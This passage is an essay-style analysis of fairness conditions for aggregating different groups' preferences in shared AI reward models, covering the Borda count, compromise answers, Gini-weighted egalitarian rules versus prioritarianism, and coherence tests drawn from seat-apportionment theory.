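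Supporters of separability can reply that Group 1 provides no reason to favour any option, since two voters rank each option first, two rank it second and two rank it third. The 2–1 preference for a over c in Group 2 should then decide the outcome. The Borda count fits this reasoning, giving 11 points to a, 10 to c and 6 to b. The two sides disagree about whether a majority over every rival matters more than overall position in the rankings, which separability can't settle.

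#### A compromise that nobody would choose alone

Compromises make the objection stronger. Suppose two equally large groups have different favourite answers, each worth 10 to its own group and nothing to the other. A third answer, a compromise, is worth 8 to both. Each group alone would choose its favourite. If the model gives the two favourites equally often, each group gets an average of 5, so both would be better off if the model always gave the compromise.

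Coherence for output shares rules out the compromise, because either group alone would move its half of the answers to its favourite. Strong population consistency also rules it out, because the compromise gets no share when either group is taken alone. Both conditions also conflict with giving everything to an option that everyone approves.

The best reply is to apply the coherence test to satisfaction instead of output. With one group's utility held at 8, no mixture of the three answers gives the other group more than 8, so the compromise passes. Separability for rankings doesn't rule out the compromise either, since the two groups disagree about every pair of answers. This argument is an inference from the definitions, but it gives a developer a reason not to treat each group's share of the answers as belonging to that group.

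#### Shared evidence

Common ground can also help with estimation, as in the shared layer of Mukherjee and colleagues, so removing C's data may change the outcome for A and B. This is a weak objection to coherence, because the test concerns C's claim on the outcome, not how useful C's data is as evidence.

### Equality and the position of indifferent groups

*Treating Broome Fairly* describes Broome's view of fairness as relational, meaning that we can't tell whether one person has been treated fairly without knowing how others have been treated. This is an objection to judging A and B apart from C only if the fairness of a choice between A and B depends directly on C's position. Coherence applies to every subset, so it also compares A with C and B with C. For Webster's method, these pairwise comparisons are enough to settle the whole division.

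Some measures of equality have this property. Under a generalised Gini rule, the lowest utility gets the largest weight, the next lowest gets a smaller one, and so on. Suppose the weights for three groups are 3, 2 and 1. Groups A and B can have utilities of either (2, 13) or (6, 6), and C's utility is the same either way.

| C's utility | Score of (2, 13) | Score of (6, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
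| 20 | 52 | 50 | (2, 13) |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | (6, 6) |

With these weights, the score is twice the total utility minus half the sum of the gaps between the three pairs of groups. The unequal outcome always has 3 more units of total utility, which adds 6 to its score. Its larger gaps subtract 4 if C has 20, but 7 if C has 1, because B is then far ahead of both the others. The rule therefore chooses the unequal outcome in the first case and the other outcome in the second. An egalitarian could reasonably say that B's lead over C should matter. But when C leaves with its utility, A and B face the same two options in both cases, so the rule for two groups can't match both choices and the coherence test is failed.

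Prioritarians avoid this problem by giving extra weight to worse-off groups without comparing them with anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view as ranking outcomes by a sum of transformed utilities, in which each extra unit of utility adds less value than the one before. If the transformation is a square root, (2, 13) beats (6, 6) by 5.02 to 4.90, but if it is a logarithm, (6, 6) wins. C's utility doesn't affect the ranking in either case.

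Prioritarians also object that if inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody benefits. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians may accept that implication, since they can still say the change is worse overall.

A stronger reply lets egalitarians keep their view. The encyclopedia entry reports a theorem about rankings that depend only on well-being, treat everyone alike and respect unanimous gains. If such a ranking is continuous and favours transfers that narrow the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person, its score can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. Every prioritarian ranking can be written this way, so a developer can care about equality and still use a coherent rule. Only some measures of inequality, such as the one in the table, conflict with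 coherence, and an egalitarian who objects to the test would have to defend one of those.

### Three separate demands

A developer could require parts and wholes to agree in several senses, and the arguments above support some of these requirements much better than others.

#### Relative weights should not depend on unrelated groups

This demand applies directly to a shared model, because it requires only a record of the weights. It prevents the reversals seen in the kidney waiting list and lets a group check its weight against its own record. It doesn't make the weights fair, since a fixed ratio of 99 to 1 satisfies it.

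*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* comes close to defending the coherence test. It writes the overall preference as a sum of the groups' preferences weighted by population share, so the ratio between two groups' weights depends only on their sizes, although the paper doesn't state this as a requirement. Methods that train for the worst-off group fail the test by design, because a group's weight depends on how badly the others are doing.

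Prioritarianism can keep much of that protection. If it adds up the square roots of the groups' utilities, a small gain counts twice as much for a group with a utility of 1 as for a group with a utility of 4, whoever else is present, because the extra weight depends on the group's own utility and not its rank. Fixed relative weights are therefore a reasonable default, and a developer who departs from them to protect the worst-off group should say so. This recommendation is an inference from the arguments about seats and welfare, not a settled view in the literature on reward models.

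#### Agreement between parts should survive pooling

The best argument for requiring value aggregation to pass the coherence test is that developers need to be able to explain the results. If the reward models for two regions both score X above Y, but the pooled model scores Y higher, the developer can't justify the result by pointing to either region. The principle of fair parts adds little support, because separability applies whether or not the regional results were fair.

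Dai and Fleisig propose a version that requires agreement among all sufficiently large subsets of people. This excludes nothing if we read it literally, because the whole population is one of its own subsets, so the requirement must be restricted to smaller subsets to have any effect. They also stress that the right conditions depend on the decision.

Brandt and colleagues' result shows that supporters of majority winners must reject the demand in its general form. Noothigattu and colleagues also defended a pooled ranking that reversed two separate ones, because the combined data contained evidence that neither dataset had alone. A reversal is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness. The developer should fix the data or the model if the reversal comes from uneven sampling or features that are too coarse, but can defend it if it comes from new evidence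 or a deliberate commitment to majority rule.

#### A subgroup's outcome should stay the same when it is taken alone

Balinski and Young defend coherence for dividing seats, and Wintein and Heilmann defend it for indivisible goods in general. When each claimant holds a separate part, coherence prevents complaints like Alice's, keeps unrelated claimants from upsetting settlements, and allows the same explanation for every subset. These reasons also apply to labelling budgets, where the groups divide a pool. They apply to output shares too if the groups have agreed that each controls its own part, but coherence can then rule out a compromise that everyone would prefer.

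Coherence is too strong a requirement for the scores of a shared reward model, because the joint score would have to match what each group wants alone. Thomson's argument supports a version of the test with fixed utilities, if the developer can measure those utilities and doesn't want an indifferent group's position to affect the choice. That version suits a negotiation in which some groups reopen the settlement and promise to leave the others no worse off.

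Balinski and Young wrote in 1977 that the choice of conditions depends on the situation, the nation and its heritage. For AI developers, the kind of thing the groups receive matters just as much.
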